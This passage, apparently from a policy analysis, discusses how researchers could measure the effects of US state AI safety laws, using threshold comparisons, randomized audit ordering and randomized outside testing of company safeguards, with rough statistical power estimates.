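Researchers could also compare developers above and below the size cut-offs. All three states reserve their strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In Illinois, smaller developers of such models must still report critical incidents, so the state will collect the same information on developers above and below the revenue threshold, which a regression discontinuity study would need.

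There may be too few companies for a reliable comparison. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says that only a few may currently meet the thresholds for revenue and computing power, and fewer still will be close to the revenue threshold. If there were three companies on each side of it, even a result in which all three regulated companies had fewer incidents than all three others would occur by chance one time in 20. The computing threshold is less useful for comparison, because a company can choose to train a model with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI also expects models below that threshold to soon be more capable than today's best.

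Randomizing the order in which companies are audited can provide stronger evidence from a small number of companies. Suppose a regulator introduces audits at five companies, one company every three months, and draws lots to choose among the 120 possible orders. If safety measures improve at each company soon after its audit, researchers can check how many of the other orders would fit the data at least as well. If none would, the chance of so close a match without any real effect is 1 in 120. This method works only if audits have a large and fairly quick effect and companies do not prepare long before their turn.

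Regulators could also randomise within companies, as California's random workplace inspections did within industries. Suppose five companies each list 20 safeguards. The regulator randomly chooses half of each company's safeguards for outsiders to test, and the companies repair what the testers find. Six months later, a different team attacks all 100 safeguards. With 50 in each group, the study would be large enough to detect a difference if the team defeated 40 per cent of the untested safeguards and 15 per cent of the tested ones, which requires about 46 per group. California has passed laws to establish a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, which could provide the testers.

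The main weakness of this design is that a company may use what it learns from testing one safeguard to repair the others, which would make the tests look less effective than they were. The 100 safeguards would also come from only five companies, so the results might not apply to other companies. Even if the study showed that outside testing makes safeguards harder to defeat, it would not show whether executives would delay a valuable model when a safeguard fails.
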